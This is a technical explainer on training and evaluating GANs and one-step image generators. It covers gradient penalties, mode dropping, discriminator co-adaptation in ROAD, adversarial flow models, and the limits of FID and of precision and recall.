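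Adding random noise to the real and generated points also makes the Dirac-GAN converge, and researchers first derived penalties of this kind as an approximation to such noise. The non-saturating loss converges in the limit of infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly. The Wasserstein GAN generally does not converge with a fixed number of discriminator updates per round, and neither does the version with a gradient penalty. Huang and colleagues explain that this older penalty pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1, so the discriminator stays steep even when the generator is right. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that this version has worked well in practice, so a method that fails on the Dirac-GAN can still be useful.

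They then proved that, for GANs in general, training with R1 or R2 and small enough learning rates converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to it. They tested R1 on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on celebrity portraits at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. GANs with R1 trained stably on both, while those without a penalty quickly collapsed.

### Beyond the neighbourhood of the equilibrium

The theorem guarantees only local convergence, meaning that training must start "sufficiently close" to a solution, and it does not specify how close. A real run starts from random weights, with generated images nothing like the data. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. Mescheder and colleagues left imperfect generators and finite samples to future work. Even where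 the theorem applies, it guarantees only that training converges to one of a set of equivalent weight settings, so a developer who knows that training has converged still does not know which setting it reached.

In Huang and colleagues' test on StackedMNIST, a collection with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, training with R1 alone diverged quickly under both the classic and the relativistic loss, although the local guarantee covers both. For the relativistic loss, they varied γ from 0.1 to 100 without finding a stable value. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Their explanation is that generated images start far from real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to limit the discriminator's slope around the generated images, where the generator gets its training signal. Adding R2 stabilised training under both losses.

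R1 alone sometimes works. The StyleGAN series relies on it, and so did Huang and colleagues' stripped-down StyleGAN2, which trained stably on faces. The StackedMNIST runs used small networks without normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network. Their results show that local convergence is not enough for stable training, but not that every GAN needs R2.

The frequency of the penalties can also matter. Developers often apply them only on some updates to save computation. When Huang and colleagues applied theirs once every 8 batches, FID worsened slightly on faces and CIFAR-10, but training failed completely on StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional toy problems. Li and colleagues apply a penalty only every 16th discriminator update and get good results.

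### Mode dropping

Stable training can still leave out part of the data. With both penalties in place, the outcomes on StackedMNIST were:

| Loss | Kinds of image produced, out of 1,000 | Divergence from the true proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Classic, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Either loss, R1 only | training diverged | training diverged |

The last column is the KL divergence of the generator's mix of kinds from an even mix. A generator that made 693 kinds equally often would have a divergence of about 0.37. The generator trained with the classic loss had a divergence of 0.927, so it must also have made some of those 693 kinds much more often than others.

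Mode dropping can persist because the generator learns only from the images it makes. If it never produces a certain kind of image, the discriminator may score that kind highly, but no generated sample is close enough for the gradient to move it there. If the samples the generator does produce look convincing, the discriminator has little to correct. The relativistic loss counters this by pairing each generated image with a real one.

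An older remedy is to give the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ from each other, which helps it detect batches of near-copies. Huang and colleagues quote figures for an earlier GAN in which this raised the number of kinds generated from 857 to 881. The gain is small compared with the one from changing the loss, although the networks differ too much for a direct comparison. All these counts depend on a separate classifier and on knowing in advance that there are 1,000 kinds. A collection of faces has no such list, and the training procedure does not show whether any faces are missing.

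### Settings that do not carry over

In theory, a gradient penalty should help, but there is little theoretical guidance on how strong to make it for a real dataset. Huang and colleagues start the penalty's strength, γ, at 150 for faces of 256 by 256 pixels and at 0.05 for CIFAR-10, a 3,000-fold difference. In both cases they reduce it to a tenth of its starting value during an early phase called burn-in, when the learning rate and other settings also change gradually. They argue that a strong penalty makes learning easier at first, when real and generated images are far apart, because it smooths both distributions.

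Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, tried to reuse the face settings on about 3,600 microscope images of human embryos. They matched the resolution, shortened the run and kept burn-in at a fifth of the run's length, but the FID stalled at around 259. Extending burn-in beyond the end of the run, so that the settings changed more slowly, lowered it to 70. Holding γ at 75 then gave an FID of 66.7, and raising γ from 15 to 150 during training gave 60. The FID fell to 36 when they raised γ from 5 to 40, used more augmentation (random alterations of the images shown to the discriminator) and trained for longer.

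They reason that a discriminator soon memorises a small dataset, so the penalty should become stronger as training goes on. This is the opposite of Huang and colleagues' schedule, and both teams have a plausible argument for their choice. The embryo experiments do not show which argument is right, even for small datasets. The final drop to 36 came from combining a lower γ, more augmentation and a longer run. Some of the earlier differences were only a few points, and results also fluctuated when runs were repeated with other random seeds. The developers can say with confidence that their final settings worked much better than the ones they copied.

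### Why the loss curves do not show quality

In most machine learning, a developer can follow progress by watching the loss. When a classifier's loss on new images falls, the classifier is improving, because the correct labels stay the same. In a GAN, however, each network is scored against an opponent that is also changing. The generator's loss can rise while its images improve if the discriminator improves faster, and it can fall while the images stay the same if the discriminator gets worse.

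The Dirac-GAN gives an extreme case. Its loss V equals −1.386 whenever θ or ψ is zero, which happens four times a lap as the pair circles. The generator is exactly on the data point at two of those moments and as far away as it ever gets at the other two. V also has this value at the true equilibrium, so a developer who saw only the loss could not tell these three states apart.

In larger GANs, steady loss curves may mean that the networks have reached a good balance, that both have stopped learning, or that the generator is producing samples that pass a weak discriminator. Mescheder and colleagues note that researchers lack a reliable measure for detecting non-convergence in high dimensions, so they first compared methods on two-dimensional data, where they could estimate the distance to the true distribution.

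### A confident discriminator and declining images

Li and colleagues recorded this problem when they distilled SDXL, a large text-to-image diffusion model, into a generator that needs only one step. Their method, ROAD, starts from the diffusion model's weights and trains with only an adversarial loss, using real photographs with captions.

The discriminator has three parts. A frozen image-recognition network called DINOv3 first turns each picture into features. A set of random filters then mixes these features, and trainable layers score the result at many positions in the image. The mixing comes from an earlier design, Projected GAN, which used it to stop the discriminator from relying on a few dominant features. In that design, the filters are set once before training and never change.

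With fixed mixing, the FID improved quickly at first, then fluctuated and slowly worsened. During this decline, the discriminator's margin, its average score for real images minus its average score for generated ones, stayed high and almost constant, so training looked steady by that measure. The discriminator's sensitivity to each of the 768 feature channels had also settled into a nearly fixed pattern, even though the generator was still changing.

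They then examined six saved copies of the model, taken every 5,000 steps from step 5,000 to step 30,000. For each copy, they kept the generator, the images and the discriminator's trained layers, but replaced the mixing with eight new random draws. With the original mixing, the margin was between 5.1 and 5.3 up to step 25,000, and 4.5 at step 30,000. With the new draws, it was about zero every time. The discriminator could separate real from generated images only with the mixing it had trained with.

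In another test, they fitted a new, simple classifier to the mixed features. From about step 2,500, it separated real from generated images less well with the mixing used in training than with a fresh one. The generator had apparently removed the differences that were easiest to detect with the training mixing and left others that a different mixing would reveal.

Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps, while keeping all the trained weights, eliminated the late decline and improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. After each redraw, the margin dropped towards zero and then recovered as the discriminator adapted. Two standard forms of augmentation, which developers use when a discriminator has memorised its training images, did not prevent the decline with fixed mixing and gave FIDs of 14.46 and 14.38. In a comparison without gradient penalties, redrawing every 2,000 or 10,000 steps also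 kept training steadier than fixed mixing.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to co-adaptation, in which the generator and discriminator specialise to one view of the features. Random filters amplify some differences between images and weaken others. By their estimate, about 12% of feature directions pass through the main pair of filters at less than a tenth of the median strength. In a simplified linear model, the generator corrects an error at a rate proportional to the square of this strength, so an error passed on at a tenth of the strength takes a hundred times as long to correct. Redrawing the filters gives each error another chance to pass through strongly.

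This account fits the measurements, but they don't confirm all of it. The linear model predicts that some errors will linger, whereas the observed images became worse. Li and colleagues call the step from lingering errors to worsening images a hypothesis. They regard the redrawing experiment as support for it, but concede that none of their results alone establishes co-adaptation.

The collapse of the margin is also weaker evidence than it appears. Trained layers depend on the arrangement of their inputs, so scrambling it would probably disable them in a healthy network too. The margin fell to zero at both step 5,000 and step 30,000, so the test does not distinguish the early part of the run from the late part. The newly fitted classifier is more informative because it could learn each arrangement.

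The redrawing experiment is good evidence that fixed mixing contributes to the decline. It does not show why, because each redraw also weakens the discriminator for a while, and that interruption might itself help. NitroFusion, another distillation method that Li and colleagues describe, regularly resets a few of its discriminator's trainable parts. A run that kept the mixing fixed but disturbed the trained layers as often as the redraws do would help separate the two explanations.

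Part of the improvement in the final system came from a change to the gradient penalty. ROAD's discriminator gives many scores per image, and the usual practice is to apply R1 to their average. If a small change to the image raises one score by 5 and lowers another by 5, the average stays the same and R1 penalises neither change, although the loss responds to each score separately. Li and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of every score, which they estimate with little computation by adding the scores with random plus and minus signs. With this penalty, the best FID was 13.62 with fixed mixing and 11.03 with redrawing. Redrawing improved FID by about 2.5 points under either penalty.

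The developers could detect the decline only by evaluating the generated images with a measure that was not part of the training. They computed the FID every 500 steps and kept the model with the lowest value.

### Diagnosing a run

*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists failure to converge, mode collapse and vanishing gradients as common problems in GAN training, with overfitting as a further problem when data are scarce. The cause is rarely clear from the losses alone, so most of the checks below require a separate measurement or a second run.

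| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores keep swinging without settling | Circling around an equilibrium; a weak gradient penalty; momentum | Rerun with a stronger penalty, no momentum or smaller steps, and see whether the swings shrink |
| The discriminator's loss soon falls to almost zero | The discriminator separates the images too easily | Measure the gradient reaching the generator; try a non-saturating loss or a stronger penalty |
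| Training suddenly diverges | The discriminator is too steep around generated images | Record its gradient on real and generated images separately; add R2 |
| Images look good but lack variety | Mode dropping | Count known kinds with a separate classifier; compare a relativistic loss |
| Outputs closely resemble training photographs | Too little data; overfitting | Search for the nearest training images; compare the discriminator's scores on training photographs and unseen ones |
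| Quality declines while the margin stays steady | Overfitting, or adaptation to a fixed part of the discriminator | Compare saved models with an outside measure; test augmentation and redrawing of any fixed random parts |

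## Scaling up: why a learned discriminator yields strong generators

A GAN is harder to train and diagnose than a network with a fixed loss. For several years developers accepted this because GANs made the sharpest images available, and many still add a discriminator to systems that could run without one. A discriminator helps because, when several outputs would all be right, a fixed error measure can give a better score to one that is wrong.

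### A pixel that is either 0 or 1

Take a pixel that is black (0) in half of all photographs and white (1) in the other half, with nothing in the rest of the picture to indicate which. A developer trains a network to predict it by minimising squared error. If the network outputs the value a, its average error is

0.5 · a² + 0.5 · (1 − a)²

The average squared error is lowest at a = 0.5, so the network learns to output a mid-grey that no photograph contains. It averages any set of possible answers in the same way, because their mean always gives the lowest error. Across a whole picture, this averaging appears as blur.

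By contrast, the best discriminator outputs 0 for grey, because its output for any pixel value is the share of that value's appearances that are real, and grey never occurs in the data. The table compares three generators by squared error and by V. The squared error is the average over pairs of a generated pixel and a randomly chosen real one. V is the GAN's value function, which the generator is trained to lower, calculated with the best discriminator.

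| Generator's output | Average squared error | V |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | −0.955 |
| 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0.5 | −1.386 |

Squared error ranks the grey generator first and gives a generator that always outputs black the same score as a perfect one. V ranks all three correctly because it compares the distribution of outputs with the distribution of the data.

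Diffusion and flow models also train with squared error, but they avoid grey pictures by taking many steps. During training, a flow model receives a mixture of a real image and noise, and in effect it learns the average of all the clean images that could be behind the mixture. From pure noise, that average is 0.5 for our pixel, so a sampler that made one full jump would land on grey from every starting point. A sampler that takes small steps runs the network again after each one, and the average changes along the way. Halfway along, with equal parts pixel and bell-curve noise, a value of 0.6 is about twice as likely to come from a 1 as from a 0, so the average rises to 0.67. As the noise shrinks, the average approaches 0 or 1. Squared error therefore causes the most trouble for models that have to finish in one or a few steps.

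Squared error also counts every difference between pixels equally. If a picture of black and white columns, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, a viewer wouldn't notice, but every pixel flips and the error is 1, the largest possible. Replacing the picture with flat grey gives an error of only 0.25. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, hypothesize that this is why flow models often produce images unlike any real photograph. They suggest that a discriminator is more sensitive to texture, sharpness and contour, and cite earlier findings that deep networks measure visual similarity better than pixel distance does.

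### A measure that changes with the generator

If deep networks measure similarity better, a developer could freeze a trained image-recognition network and use its features as the error measure. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) does this by training generators to directly lower the Fréchet distance, the statistic behind FID. This improves existing one-step generators without a discriminator.

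*AdvFD* (2026) reports that a generator trained against a frozen measure can match the feature statistics of the frozen networks while improving much more slowly when measured by networks left out of the training. The paper calls this Fréchet hacking. To address it, the paper keeps the frozen networks and adds a branch that, much like a discriminator, trains alongside the generator and detects differences the frozen networks miss.

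As a generator improves, the best discriminator's signal shifts to the features that are still wrong. Suppose that 80% of real portraits show visible pores and 20% do not, while a generator has the proportions reversed. Suppose also that it gets the colours right, and that colour and pores vary independently. The colour probabilities then cancel in the formula for the discriminator's best output. It outputs 0.8 for any face with pores and 0.2 for any face without, so the generator's gradient carries information only about pores. When half the generated faces have pores, the outputs move to 0.62 and 0.29. Once the proportions match, both are 0.5 and pores no longer produce a signal. If the eyes are still wrong, the whole signal then comes from them.

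Chen writes that the discriminator identifies weaknesses in the current generator. A real discriminator does this only approximately, since it has a limited size and gets only a few updates per round. If part of the discriminator stays fixed, as in the first version of ROAD, the generator may adapt to that part.

The training is also difficult to explain afterwards because the discriminator changes throughout. It may penalise missing pores at step 10,000 and ignore them at step 100,000, whereas a squared-error loss keeps the same formula from the first step to the last. Unless the developer saved copies of the discriminator during training, there is no record of what it penalised at each stage.

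### From DCGAN to diffusion

The early gains came mostly from better networks. DCGAN (2015), by Radford, Metz and Chintala, built both networks from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Progressive GAN (2017), by Karras and colleagues at NVIDIA, started with tiny images and added layers for finer detail during training, until it produced faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. StyleGAN (2018) redesigned the generator. BigGAN (2018), by Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, used much larger networks and batches to generate images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

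Developers also accumulated many small fixes. According to Huang and colleagues, StyleGAN's basic network still resembles DCGAN once these are removed. They compared DCGAN with a stripped-down StyleGAN2 to find which differences mattered. Training often failed without a gradient penalty, with a high learning rate or momentum, or with normalisation layers. Other differences affected only image quality. For example, DCGAN's way of enlarging the picture between layers can leave a checkerboard pattern.

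In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Their diffusion model had an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, against 6.95 for BigGAN, according to *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). It had 554 million parameters to BigGAN's 112 million and ran its network 500 times per image. Diffusion models also tended to cover more of the data, as measured by recall, which estimates the share of real images that lie close to something the generator can make. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a deeper BigGAN had a recall of 0.48, while many diffusion models reach about 0.63.

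GANs soon caught up on FID. In 2022, StyleGAN-XL reached an FID of 2.30 with 166 million parameters and one pass per image. However, its discriminator contains a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, as was the Inception network used to compute FID. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this overlap lowers FID without making the images look better to human judges. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline of GANs to unstable training and limited scalability. Transformers, the architecture behind most large models, were especially hard to train against a discriminator.

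### Explaining a recipe by removing its parts

StyleGAN2 combined so many techniques that it was hard to know which were necessary. Huang and colleagues took it apart and rebuilt it as a simpler model, R3GAN. They trained each version on 256-by-256-pixel images of faces until the discriminator had processed 5 million real images.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, unchanged | 7.52 |
| Ten features removed | 12.46 |
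| New loss: relativistic, with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| Residual blocks in both networks | 9.95 |
| Grouped convolutions and wider layers | 7.51 |
| Still wider grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

A residual block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which helps gradients pass through a deep network. A grouped convolution connects each output channel to only some of the input channels. This uses fewer weights, so the layers can be wider without increasing the total number of weights.

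The new architecture brought a gain of 4.6 points and the new loss 0.8, but the order of the changes affects this comparison. The table has no version with the new architecture and the old loss, and in the StackedMNIST experiments small residual networks diverged with R1 alone, so the new loss may have made the later gains possible. Huang and colleagues suspected that the stripped network was limiting the benefit of the new loss.

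The first step is also hard to interpret. Besides removing the ten features, Huang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fiftieth of its value and shortened the latent vector to 64 numbers. The generator also lost nearly a quarter of its parameters. The rise from 7.52 to 12.46 therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes and is weak evidence about any single feature.

Some parts helped in one design and hurt in another. StyleGAN2's generator sends a partial image from each resolution straight to the output, which its designers found useful. With the new residual blocks, the same shortcut worsened FID from 9.95 to 10.17. StyleGAN2's designers had also concluded that residual blocks harmed the generator, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite and attributed the disagreement to differences in how the two teams built the blocks. Results like these may not carry over from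 one network to another.

After full training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a latent diffusion model that needs 200 passes. On faces of 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 1.95 and the diffusion model EDM scored 2.39, although EDM has more than twice as many parameters and uses 79 passes. Their scores were closer on ImageNet at the same resolution, at 2.09 for R3GAN and 2.23 for EDM, and R3GAN's recall there, 0.59, was slightly below that of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test larger ImageNet images or text-to-image generation, and their simpler design lacks features that people use to edit StyleGAN's pictures.

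A developer who knows these results can say which ingredients matter and predict, within limits, what removing one would do. But the results do not show what the trained network computes, such as which units draw an eye or how wider layers produce better faces. Even the choice of ingredients came partly from trial and error. Huang and colleagues kept a simpler activation function because smooth ones, which are common in other modern networks, made FID worse here.

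### Adversarial training with transformers

Adversarial flow models add a penalty that fixes the transport map, which made it possible to train a standard transformer as a GAN. Lin and colleagues tested them on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The generator receives a class, such as "eagle", and produces an image in one pass. Their largest standard model, with 673 million parameters, had an FID of 2.38 between 50,000 generated images and the full training set.

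Two competing models without a discriminator used almost the same architecture and the same compressed form of the images. Both learn to jump along the paths of a flow model in one step. *SoFlow* (Luo, Yuan and Liu, 2025) reports scores of 3.43 for MeanFlow and 2.96 for its own model, SoFlow. These scores and the one from Lin and colleagues all include some form of guidance, which pushes images more strongly towards the requested class. Guidance usually improves FID but changes the range of images. Lin and colleagues guided their generator with a separate classifier during training. Without guidance or augmentation, the generator scored 3.98, better than the 8.30 of an unguided flow model that took 250 steps.

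Lin and colleagues also built a deeper generator by running the same 28 layers four times, which made 112 layers with almost no extra weights. Its FID was 1.94. A four-step model with the same computation, which had to produce an intermediate image after every 28 layers, scored 2.02. They infer that depth may limit one-step quality more than the training method does. The improvement from 2.38 to 1.94 supports this, though one pass through the deep model takes about four times as much computation as one through the standard model. The gap between 1.94 and 2.02 is too small to conclude much about the value of avoiding intermediate images.

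Their later method, continuous adversarial flow models, tests the learned measure more directly. It starts with a trained flow model, keeps its many steps, and changes only the loss. The program mixes a real photograph with noise and computes the true direction from the two, while the generator predicts a direction from the noisy image. The discriminator scores the noisy image, and the program calculates how fast that score changes along each direction. Training adjusts the discriminator so that this rate is near 1 for the true direction and near −1 for the predicted one. It then adjusts the generator to bring the rate for its predicted direction towards 1. The discriminator gets 16 updates for each generator update.

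Lin and colleagues applied this to two existing models, SiT and JiT, for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data. In a control run, each model had ten more epochs with its old squared-error loss. These are the FIDs without guidance:

| Model | Before | Ten more epochs, squared error | Ten more epochs, discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 |
| JiT | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 |

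The runs start from the same weights, so extra training alone cannot explain the improvement. The JiT control is less reliable because training with the old loss made that model worse than its released version, despite efforts to reproduce the original training. But the adversarial version also beats the released model by a wide margin.

The adversarial loss helps less when the models use guidance. At each model's best guidance setting, it improved SiT from 2.06 to 1.53 and JiT only from 1.86 to 1.80. The discriminator may therefore be correcting some of the same faults as guidance. On Z-Image, a text-to-image model, the adversarial loss raised the GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.85 with guidance and from 0.60 to 0.71 without it. GenEval checks whether the objects, colours and positions named in a prompt appear in the picture.

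The method is slower than squared error when training starts from random weights, so Lin and colleagues recommend it mainly for finishing a model. They also warn that better scores do not guarantee that the model matches the true distribution, especially for rare images.

### Strong one-step generators without a discriminator

Han and colleagues' W-Flow reached an FID of 1.29 on the same ImageNet task in one step, without a discriminator. Each round of its training has four stages:

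1. The program generates two batches of images and draws a batch of real ones.
2. It finds a cheap way to match the first generated batch with the real batch, and another to match it with the second generated batch. An image can match several others in part.
3. For each image in the first batch, it takes the average of the matched real images and subtracts the average of the matched generated ones. It moves the image along this difference to obtain a target.
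4. It updates the generator with a squared-error loss, so that the same latent vector gives something closer to the target.

Squared error does not lead to grey here because each latent vector has one target, so the loss no longer averages over black and white. Suppose half the generated pixels are at 0.4 and half at 0.6. The optimal matching pairs the darker ones with the real 0s and the lighter ones with the real 1s, so the targets are further apart than the pixels. Using a second generated batch greatly improved FID in a smaller test model, from 17.57 when the program matched the first batch with itself to 7.08.

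Like a GAN, W-Flow compares groups of images, and its training signal changes as the generator changes. But it computes the signal with a published formula, so a developer with a saved generator could recompute what a given round rewarded. That account would still be incomplete, because W-Flow compares images using features from a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and this network's weights are as hard to explain as any other's.

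The results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels are:

| Model | Discriminator | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | Yes | 1 | 6.95 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model | No | 500 | 4.59 |
| MeanFlow | No | 1 | 3.43 |
| SoFlow | No | 1 | 2.96 |
| Adversarial flow model, 28 layers | Yes | 1 | 2.38 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Yes | 1 | 2.30 |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | Yes | 1 | 1.94 |
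| Improved MeanFlow | No | 1 | 1.72 |
| W-Flow | No | 1 | 1.29 |

Good one-step generation therefore no longer requires a discriminator or a loss based on a pretrained network, since improved MeanFlow uses neither. *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation* (2026) reports an FID of 1.6 without a pretrained-feature loss, using less than a third of improved MeanFlow's training computation. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) claims a lower FID than improved MeanFlow and the other one-step methods in its comparison. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reaches an FID of 1.11 with a few steps instead of one.

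At this level, small differences in FID mean little. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* points out that recent generators get better FID scores than real photographs from ImageNet's validation set. On the paper's own measure, which uses several feature networks, even the strongest models it tested still scored far worse than the real photographs.

Using many frozen networks at once may also make a fixed measure harder to exploit. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trains a one-step generator against ten frozen networks and evaluates it with fourteen, on a scale where a fresh set of real images scores about 1. The generator scored 1.30, and the best earlier one scored about 2.05. The test could favour this generator if the fourteen networks include any used in training. Even so, the result weakens the case that the measure has to keep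 learning, although Fréchet hacking supports that case.

### Discriminators inside current systems

Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, produced by an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the picture, and its decoder rebuilds it. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the encoder turns 196,608 pixel values into 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer. So few numbers cannot specify every hair, and a decoder trained only on squared error would average over the possibilities. When Rombach and colleagues introduced latent diffusion in 2022, they trained their autoencoder with both a reconstruction error and a discriminator. The reconstruction error kept the output close to the original, and the discriminator, which scored small patches, encouraged realistic texture.

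W-Flow and the adversarial flow models both use an autoencoder from this line of work. W-Flow's generator never trains against a discriminator, but its output passes through a decoder whose training included one. To explain a patch of fur in the final image, a developer would have to find out whether the generator or the decoder produced it.

Discriminators also help with distillation. A slow model might turn noise on one side of a sharp boundary into a black pixel and noise on the other side into a white one. A fast model with less capacity may be unable to reproduce a boundary that sharp. If it trains by copying the slow model's output for each noise vector, it will produce grey near the boundary. A discriminator penalises the grey without requiring the fast model's boundary to be in exactly the same place.

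According to Lin and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, methods that learn one-step jumps without a discriminator tend to produce slightly blurry results on large text-to-image and video tasks. Developers therefore often add adversarial training or another way of matching whole distributions, and many of the best few-step models depend on such training for their final refinement. ByteDance researchers have published adversarial methods for fast image generation (SDXL-Lightning, 2024), one-step video generation (2025) and real-time interactive video (2026). Li and colleagues' ROAD is part of the same line of work. These papers show how developers build fast models, but not how many commercial services use them.

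Most of these systems add the discriminator late in training. SiT trained for 1,400 epochs with squared error and then for ten with a discriminator, and ROAD starts from the weights of a finished diffusion model. Such a generator probably learns most of what it encodes in the earlier training, whose loss the developer can state exactly.

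## Measuring what the generator has learned

A GAN provides no likelihood for a given image, so developers have to judge it by its samples. The developers of a language model can calculate the probability it assigns to a page that was not in the training data and compare two models by that figure. A GAN's developers have no such figure for checking whether a face generator can produce a woman in her eighties or will reproduce a particular training photograph.

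This is partly because a basic generator with 512 latent numbers can reach only a 512-dimensional surface in a space of about three million pixel values. Almost every photograph lies at least slightly off that surface, even if the generator can make something very similar, so the photograph's probability density under the model is zero. Developers can get a usable number by pretending that the generator adds noise to its outputs, but the result then depends on the noise they choose. Suppose a pixel is 0.6 in the photograph and 0.5 in the generator's closest output. With bell-curve noise of standard deviation 0.1, the log-likelihood of that pixel is 0.88. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it is −46.3 for the same generator. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) warn that estimated likelihoods depend heavily on such assumptions and that single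 samples can dominate the estimates.

In theory, the discriminator could help measure what the generator has learned. For an image x, the best possible discriminator's output D(x) is the share of the image's appearances that are real. The ratio D(x)/(1 − D(x)) is then how many times as common the image is in the data as among the generator's outputs, so an output of 0.8 would mean four times as common. In practice, though, discriminators tend to overfit. *This Person (Probably) Exists* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that they label real photographs as fake if those photographs were not in the training set, so a low score may mean only that the discriminator was not trained on the image.

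### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues introduced the FID as a substitute. The program passes the training images and 50,000 generated ones through the ImageNet-trained Inception network and records 2,048 numbers for each image from a layer near the end. For each set it then computes the average of every feature (m) and a covariance matrix (C), which describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With r for real and g for generated,

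FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein distance, in a version that squares the distance moved, between two bell curves with these means and covariances. With a single feature, it reduces to

FID = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

where s is the standard deviation. Suppose a feature is 0 in half of the real images and 10 in the other half, so that its mean and standard deviation are both 5. Three faulty generators would score as follows:

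| Generator's values for the feature | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 80% of images, 10 in 20% | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Both kinds equally often, but every value 3.16 too high | 8.16 | 5 | 10 |
| A bell curve centred on 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first generator makes one kind of image too rarely and the second distorts every image, yet they get the same score. The third has a perfect score, although about four fifths of its values are more than 1 away from anything in the data. Heusel and colleagues compared only means and covariances for practical reasons, so any other difference between two distributions has no effect on FID.

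FID is still much better than the earlier Inception Score, which did not use the real images. Heusel and colleagues damaged a set of celebrity portraits in six ways, including blurring them, adding black rectangles and mixing in a growing share of unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or improved.

FID also depends on the number of images. The program has to estimate about 2.1 million distinct entries of the covariance matrix from the sample. Errors in the estimated means are squared in the formula, so they add to the score instead of cancelling out. In an ImageNet experiment in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), FID clearly separated synthetic images from real ones only with more than 2,000 samples. Two FIDs are comparable only if they come from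 the same number of images, the same copy of Inception and the same image processing.

### What the Inception features respond to

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated why FID sometimes differs from human judgement. They computed the statistics for 49,999 generated images, added one more, and used gradients to map which regions of the new image affected the FID most. For faces, these regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people, so Inception responds to whatever resembles one of its 1,000 classes, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. For pictures of cats, which ImageNet covers, the regions were mostly on the cat.

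Next they lowered the FID without changing the generator. They used Inception to assign each real photograph to its most likely ImageNet class, then kept generated images only until each class held as many as in the real set. This lowered StyleGAN2's FID on faces from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11%, and on four other collections by 8% to 11%. If the selected images were better, the distance should also have improved clearly with a different feature network. With CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the same selection improved the distance on faces by only 0.7%. A more elaborate selection, which optimised FID directly over 250,000 candidate images, lowered FID much more.

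StyleGAN-XL and other GANs whose discriminators contain a network trained on ImageNet can gain the same advantage by accident, because their generators pick up ImageNet features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe one such GAN, a version of FastGAN, whose FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's although people rated its images as worse. Huang and colleagues therefore list such models separately. On face images of 256 by 256 pixels, three of them have FIDs between 1.68 and 2.72, while R3GAN has 2.75 without any ImageNet training. These scores alone are not enough to tell whether the three make better faces than R3GAN.

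FID may also distort comparisons between GANs and diffusion models. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge images from a wide range of models. People found the diffusion models' images the most realistic, but FID and other common measures did not reflect this. Stein and colleagues recommend computing such measures with features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without class labels. The close FID scores of recent GANs and diffusion models are therefore weak evidence that people would find their images equally realistic.

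### Precision and recall

Because FID combines realism and variety in one number, researchers also report the two separately. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) defines precision as the ability to generate plausible samples. Recall measures variety. A generator that produces only the same three flawless faces has high precision and low recall.

Recall is usually measured by converting the real and generated images into features and drawing a sphere around each generated image, just large enough to reach one of its nearest generated neighbours. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the real images. For example, suppose there is a single feature, with real images at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 and generated images at 0.2, 1.1 and 1.9, and each sphere reaches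 the nearest neighbour. Precision is 1 because every generated image falls inside a sphere around a real one. The spheres around the generated images contain the real images at 0, 1 and 2 but not those at 10, 11 and 12, so recall is 0.5.

Huang and colleagues report these recall figures:

| Images | R3GAN | Older GAN | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 0.47 (StyleGAN-XL) | not given |
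| Faces, 256 by 256 | 0.49 | 0.43 (StyleGAN2) | not given |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 0.63 | not given | similar |
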